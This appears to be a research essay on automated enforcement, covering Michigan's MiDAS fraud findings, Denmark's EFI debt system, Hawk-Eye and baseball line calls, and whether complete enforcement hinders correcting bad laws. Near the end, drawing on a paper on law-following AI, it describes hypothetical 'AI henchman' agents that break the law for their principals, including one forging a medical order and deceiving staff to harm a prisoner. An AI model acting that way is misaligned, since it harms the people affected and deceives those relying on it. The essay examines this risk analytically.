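In the autumn of 2012, the agency laid off 432 people, about a third of its workforce, leaving about 800. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Wyant, 2012) reports that the cuts were expected to save $35 million a year. Bridge Magazine later wrote that MiDAS had essentially replaced human beings.

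The official explanation, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012), was instead that the federal government pays states less to administer benefits when unemployment falls. Michigan's unemployment rate had dropped from a peak of 14.2% to 8.6%. More than 175 of those who lost their jobs were temporary workers hired during the recession, and about half of all states were making similar adjustments. Michigan had signed the main software contract in August 2011, so managers may well have expected to need fewer people, but the falling workload alone could explain the cuts. Comparing Michigan with states that had a similar drop in claims but no new fraud software would help show whether the software contributed.

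Whatever the reason for the layoffs, the agency was badly understaffed before MiDAS started. In August 2012 it received more than a million calls and answered fewer than 10% of them. It also stopped sending staff to some hearings where employers contested claims as fraudulent. *Employers* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that after state senators questioned him harshly, the agency's head promised to resume sending staff to the larger cases.

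This made mistakes harder for claimants to correct. Jason Doss, a car worker, learned he had been accused of fraud when money went missing from his pay in March 2015. He called five or ten times before he got through, then waited 45 minutes and was told only that he owed $84,000. Grifka took his pay stubs to an agency office three times, without success.

### The staff who spoke up

Some people inside the agency knew early that something was wrong. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Law professor Steve Gray told Bridge Magazine that employees had privately warned him in 2014 about the computer's decisions.

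The appeals should also have been a warning. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), which covers a report by the state auditor, the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. They sided with it on 8% of fraud findings, according to Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a trade union federation's hostile account of the same audit.

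The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote to her that a computer was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The employees who warned her could evidently still recognise a bad fraud finding after nearly two years of automation.

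Trained staff took over all new fraud findings that same month, while MiDAS continued to run the rest of the benefit system. The agency could do this quickly because it still had examiners. But bringing them back didn't make the agency's decisions reliable. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of its decisions in the cases they heard. As with appeals against platforms, that figure isn't an error rate, and the cases covered all kinds of disputes, not just fraud.

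### Seven years of repairs

The old findings remained in force after the automatic findings ended. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to suspend collection, but the agency took another $196 from Doss's pay on 3 February, the day after it settled the lawsuit. By then it had taken more than $14,000 from him. The settlement required it to review the old findings. The agency finished the review in August 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million. About 500 people had not claimed their refunds by early 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

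Compensation for the harm itself took longer. In July 2022, Michigan's supreme court ruled 4–3 that people could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, according to the Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). Bridge Michigan reported that the state settled a class action for $20 million that autumn.

Claimants had less success against individual officials. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims. The four people still suing had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

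Michigan's legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches that a computer identifies. But the agency still depended on MiDAS, which caused a different problem during the pandemic. When Congress created emergency benefits in 2020, MiDAS could handle only a few kinds of fraud on the new claims. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that the system wasn't programmed to handle cases such as false documents or to impose the related penalties. As a result, the agency couldn't use MiDAS to record some of the fraud that did occur.

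That is a loss of organisational means, although MiDAS may not have caused it. The agency had relied on a mainframe for 30 years before MiDAS, and that might have been just as hard to reprogram. In April 2023 the agency signed a contract for a replacement with "significant programming flexibility", according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). The launch was still planned for 2025 when the agency published *UIA phone services currently limited due to internet outage* (2024). The same notice describes the agency's head as its 11th director in 11 years, and that turnover probably didn't help the agency learn from the first failure.

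### Denmark moves 19 million debts

Denmark merged its municipal and state tax administrations in 2005 and planned to have one authority, SKAT, collect unpaid debts to public bodies. A single computer system, EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, "a common collection system"), would replace several older ones. The parliamentary ombudsman asked that year how EFI would comply with administrative law. He got an answer almost nine years later, when part of the system was already running, according to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014).

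SKAT collected unpaid taxes and also debts owed to about 800 outside creditors, including local councils, utilities and the police. A debtor might owe both a parking fine and child support. SKAT first tried to agree on a payment plan. If that failed, it could deduct money from the debtor's wages, seize property or report the debtor to a credit register.

Debts expire, which makes them difficult for a computer to collect. Most lapse after three years, and others after five or ten. SKAT can restart the time limit on many debts, for example by starting to deduct money from wages, but on some, such as fines, the limit is absolute. To collect lawfully, EFI needed the right expiry date for every debt.

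Rigsrevisionen's *SKATs forvaltning af restancer* (2014), a report by Denmark's national audit office, found that SKAT knew before the launch that some of the old records had wrong expiry dates. A data analysis that began in 2009 examined whether the records were complete and could be moved, but it was based on the assumption that they were correct and that the debts were legally valid. SKAT drew up a list of errors to fix but did not finish it.

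SKAT began winding down its collection work in April 2013 and stopped it completely in August, while it moved 19.1 million debts owed by 600,000 debtors into EFI. The move introduced new errors. Some debts appeared twice, and others showed the original sum instead of the balance still owed. SKAT launched the first part of EFI in September anyway and expected the rest to follow quickly, but the system was still incomplete in December 2014.

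Employees had to do by hand the work that the missing parts of the system should have done. SKAT had not planned how many people this would need or for how long. By September 2014 the problems were so serious that it assigned 80% of its collection resources to fixing them until the end of the year. The collection division had about 1,200 full-time posts, so this left the equivalent of roughly 240 people to collect debts for the whole country.

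### Why the debt figures are hard to read

Rigsrevisionen found that Denmark's total uncollected debt rose from 81.1 billion kroner in 2012 to 86.8 billion in 2013. The published total had fallen from 79.1 billion to 64.5 billion, but SKAT had stopped counting tax debts that were on hold while the taxpayer disputed them. Rigsrevisionen corrected for this and for other uncertainties.

Under the new definition, the debt grew to 74.2 billion kroner (about $11 billion) by the end of August 2015. Skatteministeriet's *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131* (2015), the tax ministry's answer to a parliamentary question, says it is impossible to estimate how much of this was due to EFI. This is probably right, since interest alone added around half a billion kroner a year, and the ministry had told parliament before the launch, in *SAU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 307*, that debts were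 rising and that EFI was late.

SKAT also faced falling budgets and stricter demands for efficiency between 2011 and 2014, according to *Beretning om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring*, a report from parliament's auditors, Statsrevisorerne. The 2005 merger was expected to produce large savings, and EFI came out of the same reform. Denmark came closer than Michigan to cutting costs in expectation of software, although the savings were meant to come from the merger as a whole.

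### Collection without EFI

In August 2015 the tax minister was still describing plans to get EFI working. The following month, the government's legal adviser reported that EFI had been collecting expired debts, and SKAT suspended all automated collection. Less than a week later, the press published a draft report by the consultancy Accenture, which had spent months examining the system. Accenture concluded that EFI had fundamental faults that could not be fixed, according to DKnyt's *Rapport*.

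Collections then fell from about 450–500 million kroner a month to about 110 million. The fall shows how little the authority could collect once the automated system was switched off. Testing whether that ability had eroded would require figures from before April 2013, when SKAT began winding down its older methods.

A shortage of staff was only part of the reason. In a later follow-up, Rigsrevisionen reports that SKAT had 1,027 people working on collection in May 2017, more than in 2015 and not far below the 1,200 posts of 2014. But before they could pursue a debt, someone had to check, by hand or with a new software filter, that it had not expired. Unlike Wikipedia's volunteers when their bot broke down, SKAT's employees couldn't trust their records, and skill at negotiating with debtors could not have made up for that.

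Denmark broke SKAT up in 2018 and moved debt collection to a separate agency, Gældsstyrelsen. A commission of inquiry began questioning up to 106 witnesses in March 2019, according to The Local's *Danish tax commission begins interviews in major investigation* (2019). Rigsrevisionen (2020) described the tax administration as still rebuilding, with extra resources, and concluded that the savings planned in 2005 were no longer relevant.

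### Four delays

When an automated enforcement system fails, it takes time to detect the failure, stop the system, return decisions to people and repair the harm.

| Delay | Michigan | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Employees were raising concerns in 2014, within about 14 months of the launch | SKAT knew of serious errors in the data before the launch |
| Stop | August 2015, 22 months after the launch | September 2015, 24 months after the launch |
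| Restore | The same month, for new fraud findings | Staff took over at once, but collections fell by about three-quarters |
| Repair | Two years to review the cases, seven to settle the class action | The tax administration was still rebuilding after five years |

In both cases, as at TD Bank, employees noticed the problems fairly soon but managers took a long time to act, whereas the worry about automation is that detection will be the slow part. Both agencies had spent years and a great deal of money on their systems. SKAT had also shut down its old ones, so it had nothing to go back to.

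The difference in the third row has less to do with skill than with the consequences of pausing enforcement. Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings without harming the people it would have accused, and the agency could investigate actual fraud later. When SKAT stopped collecting, debts kept expiring, and the state permanently lost some of that money. An agency can take back control of enforcement much more easily if its cases can wait.

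### Bad rules, bad data and bad projects

Much of the damage in Michigan and Denmark would have happened without automation. One test of automation's role is whether people following the same rules, with the same records, would have done the same harm.

In Michigan, income spreading and the rule that silence meant fraud were agency policies, and investigators who applied them got 44% of their cases wrong. The penalties, set by state law and the harshest in the country, gave the agency little financial reason to doubt its findings. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Bad data may also have contributed. Government Technology reports that judges' decisions and internal records pointed to a problem with importing data from the old mainframe, which officials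 would neither confirm nor deny.

In Michigan, automation led to more penalties and removed the people who might have hesitated to impose them. An examiner who thought a quadruple penalty too harsh could look for a reason not to apply it. MiDAS, the automated system, applied the rule to tens of thousands of people, often overnight.

Denmark's failure was mostly an ordinary project failure. SKAT launched an unfinished system with data it knew to be faulty, and other government systems that were supposed to send it debts did not work properly either. The wrong expiry dates were older than EFI, but automation made them more dangerous. A collector handling one debt at a time may notice that a debt looks too old, while EFI acted on whatever date it had. Because every debt was put into one system, its failure stopped collection from working nearly everywhere.

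Neither case offers much evidence of deskilling. Decisions were fully automatic for two years at most, and people kept doing related work throughout. The losses were mainly in organisational means, namely phone lines that someone answered in Michigan and usable records in Denmark.

A small trial could have exposed both problems before they spread. If Michigan had asked experienced examiners to recheck 200 of the computer's findings in the first month, and they had reversed findings at the same rate as the later review, they would have overturned about 170. But examiners who followed the agency's rules would have approved many of those findings, because the rules treated averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires as proof of fraud. The trial would have worked only if the examiners had been free to say that the rules were wrong.

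## Line calls in tennis and strike calls in baseball

In tennis and baseball, cameras can show within seconds whether an official's call was right, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency took two years to find out how many of its fraud findings were wrong. Cameras can also show whether officials get better or worse once a machine starts checking them, which is almost impossible to learn from the records of police forces, banks or benefit agencies.

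### Tennis officials before and after Hawk-Eye

Men's professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye reviews in March 2006. Hawk-Eye combines pictures from six to ten cameras to estimate where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm (a tennis ball is 67 mm wide). Up to nine line judges still called balls in or out, and a chair umpire could overrule them, but players could now challenge a call. A large screen then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the original call was right.

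In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared seven tournaments without Hawk-Eye reviews and 28 with them, held between 2005 and 2008. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye had recorded matches during a trial period, before players could challenge calls. The data cover 698 men's singles matches and show where each ball bounced, but not what the officials called. The researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the officials must have wrongly treated it as in. Separate records of players' challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had changed.

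For every 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, the officials made this many mistakes:

| Mistake | Without review | With review, before challenges | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, officials called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, officials called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

There is no sign that officials became careless once they knew a machine would catch some of their mistakes. After allowing for differences between matches, they made 1.1 fewer mistakes per 100 close calls, a change small enough to be due to chance.

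The type of mistake changed more clearly. When calls could be reviewed, officials called "in" on 49% of balls that landed within 20 mm of a line, up from 43%. For balls that landed just out, their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed just in, it fell by 4.1 points, although that fall taken alone could be due to chance. For serves this close to the line, the overall error rate rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%.

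The study was not an experiment, and nearly all the tournaments without reviews came before those with them. When the researchers looked only at tournaments that appear in both groups, the shift between the two types of mistake was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. However, a leading official told them that umpires' training and the instructions to line judges had not changed over the period.

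### The cost of being overruled

Almog and colleagues originally explained the shift by the embarrassment of being overruled. If officials wrongly let play continue, a successful challenge ends the point. If they wrongly call a ball out, they stop a rally that nobody can restart. The umpire then has to choose between ordering a replay and giving the challenger the point, often in front of angry players and spectators.

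The 2024 version of the study estimated how much review changed officials' dislike of each type of mistake. It assumed that officials concentrate harder only as long as the extra effort seems worthwhile. The researchers used the calls made without review to estimate how difficult it was to be accurate, then worked out how much officials must have disliked each type of mistake to make the calls they did under review. They concluded that officials under review cared twice as much as before about wrongly calling a ball out.

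A simplified version of the reasoning shows how this affects a call. An official who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should call a ball out only if the chance that it is out exceeds:

cost of a wrong "out" ÷ (cost of a wrong "out" + cost of a wrong "in")

If a wrong "out" and a wrong "in" are equally bad, the official needs to be more than 50% sure that a ball was out before calling it out. If a wrong "out" is twice as bad, the official needs to be more than 67% sure, and so calls more of the doubtful balls in.

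The researchers dropped the estimate when they revised the study in November 2026 and now treat embarrassment as one of several possible causes. Officials did react to being overruled. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they were more likely to call later close balls in. Reversing an "in" call had the opposite effect, but a smaller one.

Officials may also have been learning from the reviews. Without reviews, wrong "out" calls were much more common than wrong "in" calls, but with them the two were almost equally common. This would happen if officials had learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out. The rise in mistakes on the closest serves fits this explanation less well, since learning should not make officials worse.

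### Wimbledon without line judges

Wimbledon let players challenge calls from 2007 to 2024 and abolished challenges in 2025. That year it also replaced its line judges with an automated system that makes the calls using more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, according to RNZ (2025).

On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court when someone accidentally switched off the line-calling system on part of one side of the court. It stayed off for a whole game and missed three calls. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, made two of them himself without knowing the system was off. The third came when Pavlyuchenkova was a point away from winning the game and Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out. Nobody called it. Helwerth stopped play, made a phone call and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won it and then the game, although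 Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

Under the rules, the chair umpire must make the call if the system fails to. The players replay the point only if the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out. If so, he should have given her the point. But Wimbledon's organisers initially said that he had "followed the established process", according to LatestLY, and Kartal thought a replay was the fairest solution.

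Confusion about who had the right to decide explains Helwerth's failure to make the call at least as well as the idea that automation had made him less able to judge a ball. He had called two others without the machine in the same game, and electronic calling had been in use at Wimbledon for only a week. Under electronic calling, silence normally means that the ball was in. When Helwerth saw a ball land out and heard nothing, he couldn't know whether the machine had failed or had judged the ball in. The phone call should have ended that doubt, so he may also have been reluctant to decide such an important point alone, as Pavlyuchenkova suspected.

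The loss of organisational means is much clearer. A year earlier, a line judge would have been watching that line, and Pavlyuchenkova could have challenged a bad call. Associated Press (2025) links the replayed point to Wimbledon's decision to scrap its review procedure. One umpire now had to do a job that up to nine line judges used to share.

The organisers apologised to both players and reviewed their procedures. They told Sky Sports that they had changed the Hawk-Eye system. Players' complaints resurfaced after another error a few days later.

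Tennis organisers could easily test whether chair umpires are losing their skill. Umpires could privately record their own calls on close balls during ordinary matches before hearing the machine's, and organisers could compare their accuracy from year to year. Finding enough line judges to return to human calling might be harder, since in 2025 the French Open was the only Grand Slam tournament that still used them.

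### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball, the top North American league, chose to keep its umpires. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike. Otherwise, it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge a call immediately by tapping his head. Cameras then determine where the pitch went, and the result is final. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge that succeeds.

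Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, or 4.35 a game, and the system reversed 54% of the challenged calls, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Like the reversal rate for appeals on platforms, this figure covers only contested decisions, so it is not the officials' overall error rate. Catchers succeeded in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers in 40%.

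Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, measured the umpires' own accuracy using 4.1 million pitches thrown between 2015 and August 2026. For fastballs of the most common type that passed within three inches of the edge of the zone, umpires made these mistakes:

| Mistake | 2015–2025 average | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Called a strike on a pitch outside the zone | 41.9% | 25.0% |
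| Called a ball on a pitch inside the zone | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| All wrong calls | 27.1% | 19.9% |

An umpire can improve by putting the edge of the zone in a better place or by seeing more precisely where each pitch goes. To separate these, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the calls:

chance of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + a) ÷ s))

Here *d* is how many inches inside the edge the pitch was, *a* is how far outside the true edge the umpire draws the line, and *s* measures how blurred that line is. If the line is in the right place, the umpire calls strikes on 73% of pitches an inch inside the zone when *s* is 1 inch, and on 77% when *s* is 0.82 inches.

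For these fastballs, *s* fell from an average of 1.00 in earlier seasons to 0.82 in 2026, but umpires had been getting more precise for years, and that trend predicted about the same figure. The unexpected change was in *a*, as umpires used a tighter zone than the trend predicted. This is why they called far fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone but did no better on pitches inside it.

The challenge system may not have caused this change, because the league redefined the strike zone in the same season. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the zone is now a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, as wide as the plate, with a top and bottom that depend on the batter's height. Lee and colleagues used this zone to judge calls from every season, so some of the older "mistakes" may have been correct under the rules of the time. All umpires also started under the new system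 at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

Being overruled seems to have affected umpires only briefly. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly wider strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. By the start of the umpire's next game, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

Players are also learning to judge pitches in a new way. Aaron Boone, the New York Yankees' manager, compared knowing when to challenge to "a new muscle". Players still miss many chances to overturn wrong calls. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team had a challenge left, batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side 31% to 65%.

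### Correcting officials or replacing them

Baseball's automated system takes almost no practice away from umpires, and lost practice is where the worry about automation begins. Umpires still call every pitch, and they now get immediate feedback on some of their mistakes. Their precision has kept improving at about the usual rate. One season is too short to rule out a slow decline, but any decline would show up in the data while the system was still running. At Wimbledon, line judges no longer make calls, so their precision can't be measured.

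A system that corrects officials is also easier to do without than one that replaces them. If baseball's cameras failed, the umpire's calls would stand and the game could continue, with more mistakes. Wimbledon had to rely on an umpire who had no line judges or review to help him.

The argument for replacing line judges with machines is that challenges leave many mistakes uncorrected. After players' challenges, 9% of close tennis calls were still wrong, while a machine with an average error of a few millimetres would get nearly all of them right. Wimbledon's chair, Debbie Jevans, said that players had wanted electronic calling. A player who loses a match to a bad call may not care much whether line judges stay in practice, and a failure that loses someone one game in several years might be acceptable in return for fewer bad calls.

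Replacement can also reduce favouritism. South Korea's professional league has automated all ball and strike calls since 2024, and the University of Michigan's *Batter Up, Bias Down* (2026) reports that this curbed umpires' bias towards star hitters. But correction may have some of the same effect. In Major League Baseball, umpires used to call a smaller strike zone for frequent All-Stars than for other batters, and that gap narrowed in 2026.

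### Why law is harder

Some legal questions resemble line calls. A camera can measure a car's speed about as objectively as Hawk-Eye can locate a ball, but it can't determine whether the driver had a good reason to hurry. Michigan's software also couldn't determine whether a claimant had meant to cheat.

Even in baseball, what counts as a correct call is partly a choice. The league tested automated calls for seven years, and early versions followed the rulebook's three-dimensional strike zone more closely than later ones. Players found those early calls unfamiliar, so the league adjusted the automated zone to fit what umpires had been calling. A legislature that automated a law might find a similar gap between the written rule and the one people are used to.

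The machine also has to be more accurate than the person it corrects. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing system is nearly perfect, as Hawk-Eye is. If Michigan had used its fraud software to overrule examiners, it would have replaced many correct decisions with wrong ones.

Officials who want to avoid being overruled may also shift towards a more harmful kind of mistake. In tennis, the extra wrong "in" calls did little damage because wrong "out" calls fell by more. The researchers calculated that the officials' change in behaviour would have made the review system less valuable if a wrong "in" call had been more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call. In criminal trials, convicting an innocent person could easily be at least four times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one.

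In baseball, both teams can challenge calls, so umpires hear about mistakes in both directions. In law enforcement, people rarely appeal a decision to let them off. An agency that wanted to copy baseball would therefore also need to sample cases in which officials imposed no penalty, just as platforms have to sample the posts they left up.

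## Complete enforcement and the correction of bad laws

Cameras can show that an umpire misjudged a pitch, but not that the strike zone is a bad rule. Societies have often discovered bad laws because people broke them, officials ignored the breaches or juries refused to convict. Complete enforcement, which prevents or punishes almost every breach, could therefore leave a community with fewer ways to find out which of its laws are wrong. Legislators could still repeal those laws, but they would see less reason to.

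### What a breach can reveal

People who quietly break a law give everyone else evidence about it. If they do something forbidden for years and no harm follows, the ban starts to look unnecessary. Leniency also provides evidence about a law. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the stolen goods at 39 shillings. Parliament later abolished the death penalty for such thefts. Software that priced the goods accurately would have led to more executions and removed one sign that the law was too severe. Civil disobedience, which means breaking a law openly in protest, forces the public to see the law being enforced.

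Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, argues that complete enforcement by technology would impede the development of legal systems. According to Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, enforcement has always been partial because officials have limited time and attention, but AI systems working at superhuman speed could find and penalise even trivial offences. Kolt fears that this would end civil disobedience, and that people who wanted to challenge a law might be penalised before any court had heard them.

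US constitutional law may not prevent complete enforcement. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* points out that newer technology can detect contraband in a bedroom drawer without anyone opening the drawer.

The argument applies to some laws more than others. Stanford CIS (2010), a law school centre that studies the internet, discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's fear that complete enforcement would lock in mistakes, and asks whether a society that could make murder impossible would decline to do so. Surely nobody would keep murder possible just to learn whether the ban is wise. The argument matters for laws that a society might be wrong about, but people often can't tell in advance which laws those are.

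### Minnesota's sodomy law

Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, twelve years after gay sex stopped being a crime there. *The Value of Breaking the Law* argues that this reform would probably not have been possible if the police had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s.

The state's history partly supports this. The police left most couples alone, so gay people could live together, and their families and neighbours could see that nothing terrible followed. Allan Spear, a state senator, came out in 1974 and kept winning elections. In 1993 the legislature banned discrimination against gay people, although the sodomy law was still in force. A state judge struck that law down in 2001. Voters rejected a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage in 2012, and the legislature legalised it the following year.

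Under complete enforcement, many of the people who changed their neighbours' minds would have been in prison or living alone. But the example doesn't prove that people had to break the law to reform it. The law banned sexual acts, not being gay, so people could have campaigned without breaking it. Minnesotans could also learn from other states, starting with Illinois, where a repeal took effect in 1962. Complete enforcement in one place is less of an obstacle to correcting a bad law if people can see how others live under different laws.

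### Punishing a breach and preventing it

In December 1955, a bus driver in Montgomery, Alabama, told Rosa Parks to give up her seat to a white passenger. She refused, and the police arrested her. Black residents boycotted the buses for more than a year, and in November 1956 the US Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation in a case that other Black women had brought.

Minnesota's couples needed to avoid being caught by the police, but Rosa Parks did not, because her arrest drew people's attention to the law. A camera that caught every offender would still have allowed her protest, but a bus that would not move until passengers sat where the law required would have prevented it. Stanford CIS makes the same point about the writer Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax. If the authorities had deducted the tax from his pay automatically, he could not have refused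 to pay it.

| How far enforcement goes | Quiet breach, as in Minnesota | Open defiance, as in Montgomery | Challenging the law in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police catch some offenders | Possible | Possible | Possible as a defence to a charge |
| Software catches nearly all of them | Rare, because it is too costly | Possible for people willing to accept the penalty | Possible, but the penalty may come first |
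| A device prevents the breach | Impossible | Impossible, so protest must take another form | No charge to defend, so somebody must challenge the device |

Prevention therefore does more damage to the correction of laws than detection does, even if both produce the same compliance.

### Obeying without judging

Complete enforcement might also make people worse at recognising bad laws. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) argues that people follow a rule properly only if they understand it, could break it and can ask lawmakers to justify it. If a device ensures compliance for them, they get no practice in deciding whether the rule deserves obedience. He borrows the phrase "automation of virtue" from Ian Kerr, a Canadian legal scholar who wrote in 2010 about digital locks, the software that stops people from copying films or e-books. Kerr feared that automating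 virtue would lead to a "moral disability". The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword has similarly argued that a moral community needs people who choose to do right, so they must be able to do wrong.

This is the deskilling argument applied to citizens instead of officials, and the evidence is no better. None of these scholars measured people's moral judgment before and after a device took over a decision. A driver with an alcohol lock, which stops her car from starting if she is drunk, can still think clearly about drink-driving laws and still makes many other moral choices. Günther himself concedes that it would be hard to object publicly to such a lock or to a speed limiter, and he treats the problem as one of degree.

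Günther's argument is stronger against personalised rules. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett describe "microdirectives", in which the legislature sets a goal and software turns it into an order for one person at one moment. For example, a driver with twelve years' experience might get a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Günther objects that citizens would not know which orders other people received, so they couldn't put themselves in one another's place. They would also struggle to tell whether a bad outcome was due to the rule or to chance.

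In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) describe automated copyright notices as an early example of microdirectives. These notices tell a recipient to remove particular material or prove that it is lawful. Penney and Schneier doubt that people could effectively challenge a computer's interpretation of the law in court, since US defendants have already struggled to obtain the code behind breathalysers.

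### Grant's reply

Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, expected complete enforcement to make it harder for a society to build momentum to change unjust laws. Ulysses S. Grant had claimed the opposite in his 1869 inaugural address as US president, saying he knew of no method of getting bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". If a bad law hurts everybody, voters will demand its repeal, but a law that officials rarely enforce can survive for decades. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* presents a modern version of Grant's argument, in which public frustration with complete enforcement pushes a democracy to write better laws.

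Minnesota's history can also support Grant's view. Because the police left most couples alone, legislators felt little pressure to repeal the sodomy law. Judges and employers in the United States could still cite such laws against gay parents and job applicants. Officials also tend to be lenient toward people they like, as the Florida highway patrol's discounts for speeding drivers showed. Anchoring Truths expresses the hope that complete enforcement would end the practice of choosing a person and then looking for a crime to charge them with.

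Juries can be lenient for terrible reasons too. In September 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men later admitted to a magazine that they had killed him. An acquittal is evidence of what jurors think of the law or of the victim, and telling which takes some moral judgment.

### Who pays and who can vote

Grant's method works only if enforcement angers many voters. Suppose a million adults live under a law that 300,000 of them break each year, and the police catch 1% of the offenders. Complete enforcement would raise the number of people penalised from 3,000 to 300,000, or 30% of the electorate. If only 10,000 people break the law, complete enforcement would penalise 1% of the electorate, and most other voters may never notice.

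It also matters whether those people can vote. Montgomery had enforced bus segregation for decades, but Alabama kept most of its Black residents from voting, so their anger put little pressure on legislators. Reform came through a boycott and the federal courts.

The automated systems described earlier fit this pattern loosely. Toronto's cameras fined vehicle owners, a large group of voters, and the province banned the cameras soon after the premier first threatened to. Michigan's software produced fraud findings against only about one resident in 200, and the automatic findings continued for nearly two years. But Toronto's cameras had been running for more than five years before the ban, so the difference in how quickly the two governments acted may have had other causes.

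Public anger may also end the enforcement without changing the law. Ontario banned speed cameras but kept the speed limits. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) observes that people often resent complete enforcement even of laws they support, and cites a speed camera that issued millions in fines before Zurich scrapped it. Anger at strict enforcement is therefore better evidence that people dislike being fined than that the law is bad.

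The anger may not last, either. Once people expect a penalty for every violation, most will obey, and the number of fines will fall. A legislature could easily take this as proof that the law is working, because official statistics don't include the worthwhile things people have stopped doing.

Grant is most likely to be right about laws that many voters break and that carry visible penalties. Being able to break a law, or to be treated leniently for breaking it, matters more when the law burdens a small or powerless group, but officials are often least lenient with those people. A legislature that wanted complete enforcement could partly make up for the information it would lose by suspending a law in one region for a year to see what happens, or by making laws expire unless it renews them.

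### Enforcers who refuse

Even a ruler who can ignore voters needs people to carry out orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, some of whom might refuse. Workers outside government could also resist, which would make seizing power less profitable.

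Reluctance can also matter on a small scale in ordinary offices, as it did among Michigan's benefit examiners before software began making fraud findings in their place.

This protection often fails. Most officials obey most orders, and bus drivers and police officers in Montgomery enforced segregation for decades. But a ruler can't know in advance who will refuse, and that uncertainty may discourage the most extreme plans.

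O'Keefe and colleagues worry about replacing officials with AI agents, systems that could do anything a skilled person can do at a computer. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to the person it works for and will break the law for them whenever it is likely to get away with it. Human officials may hesitate to break the law because they could be imprisoned or sued, but these fears would not deter an AI agent.

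In one example, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's order for the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The missed doses permanently damage his eyesight. He can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the order, he may have no one to sue, because the agent isn't legally a person, it deceived the medical staff, and some states are immune from such lawsuits.

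### AI that refuses illegal orders

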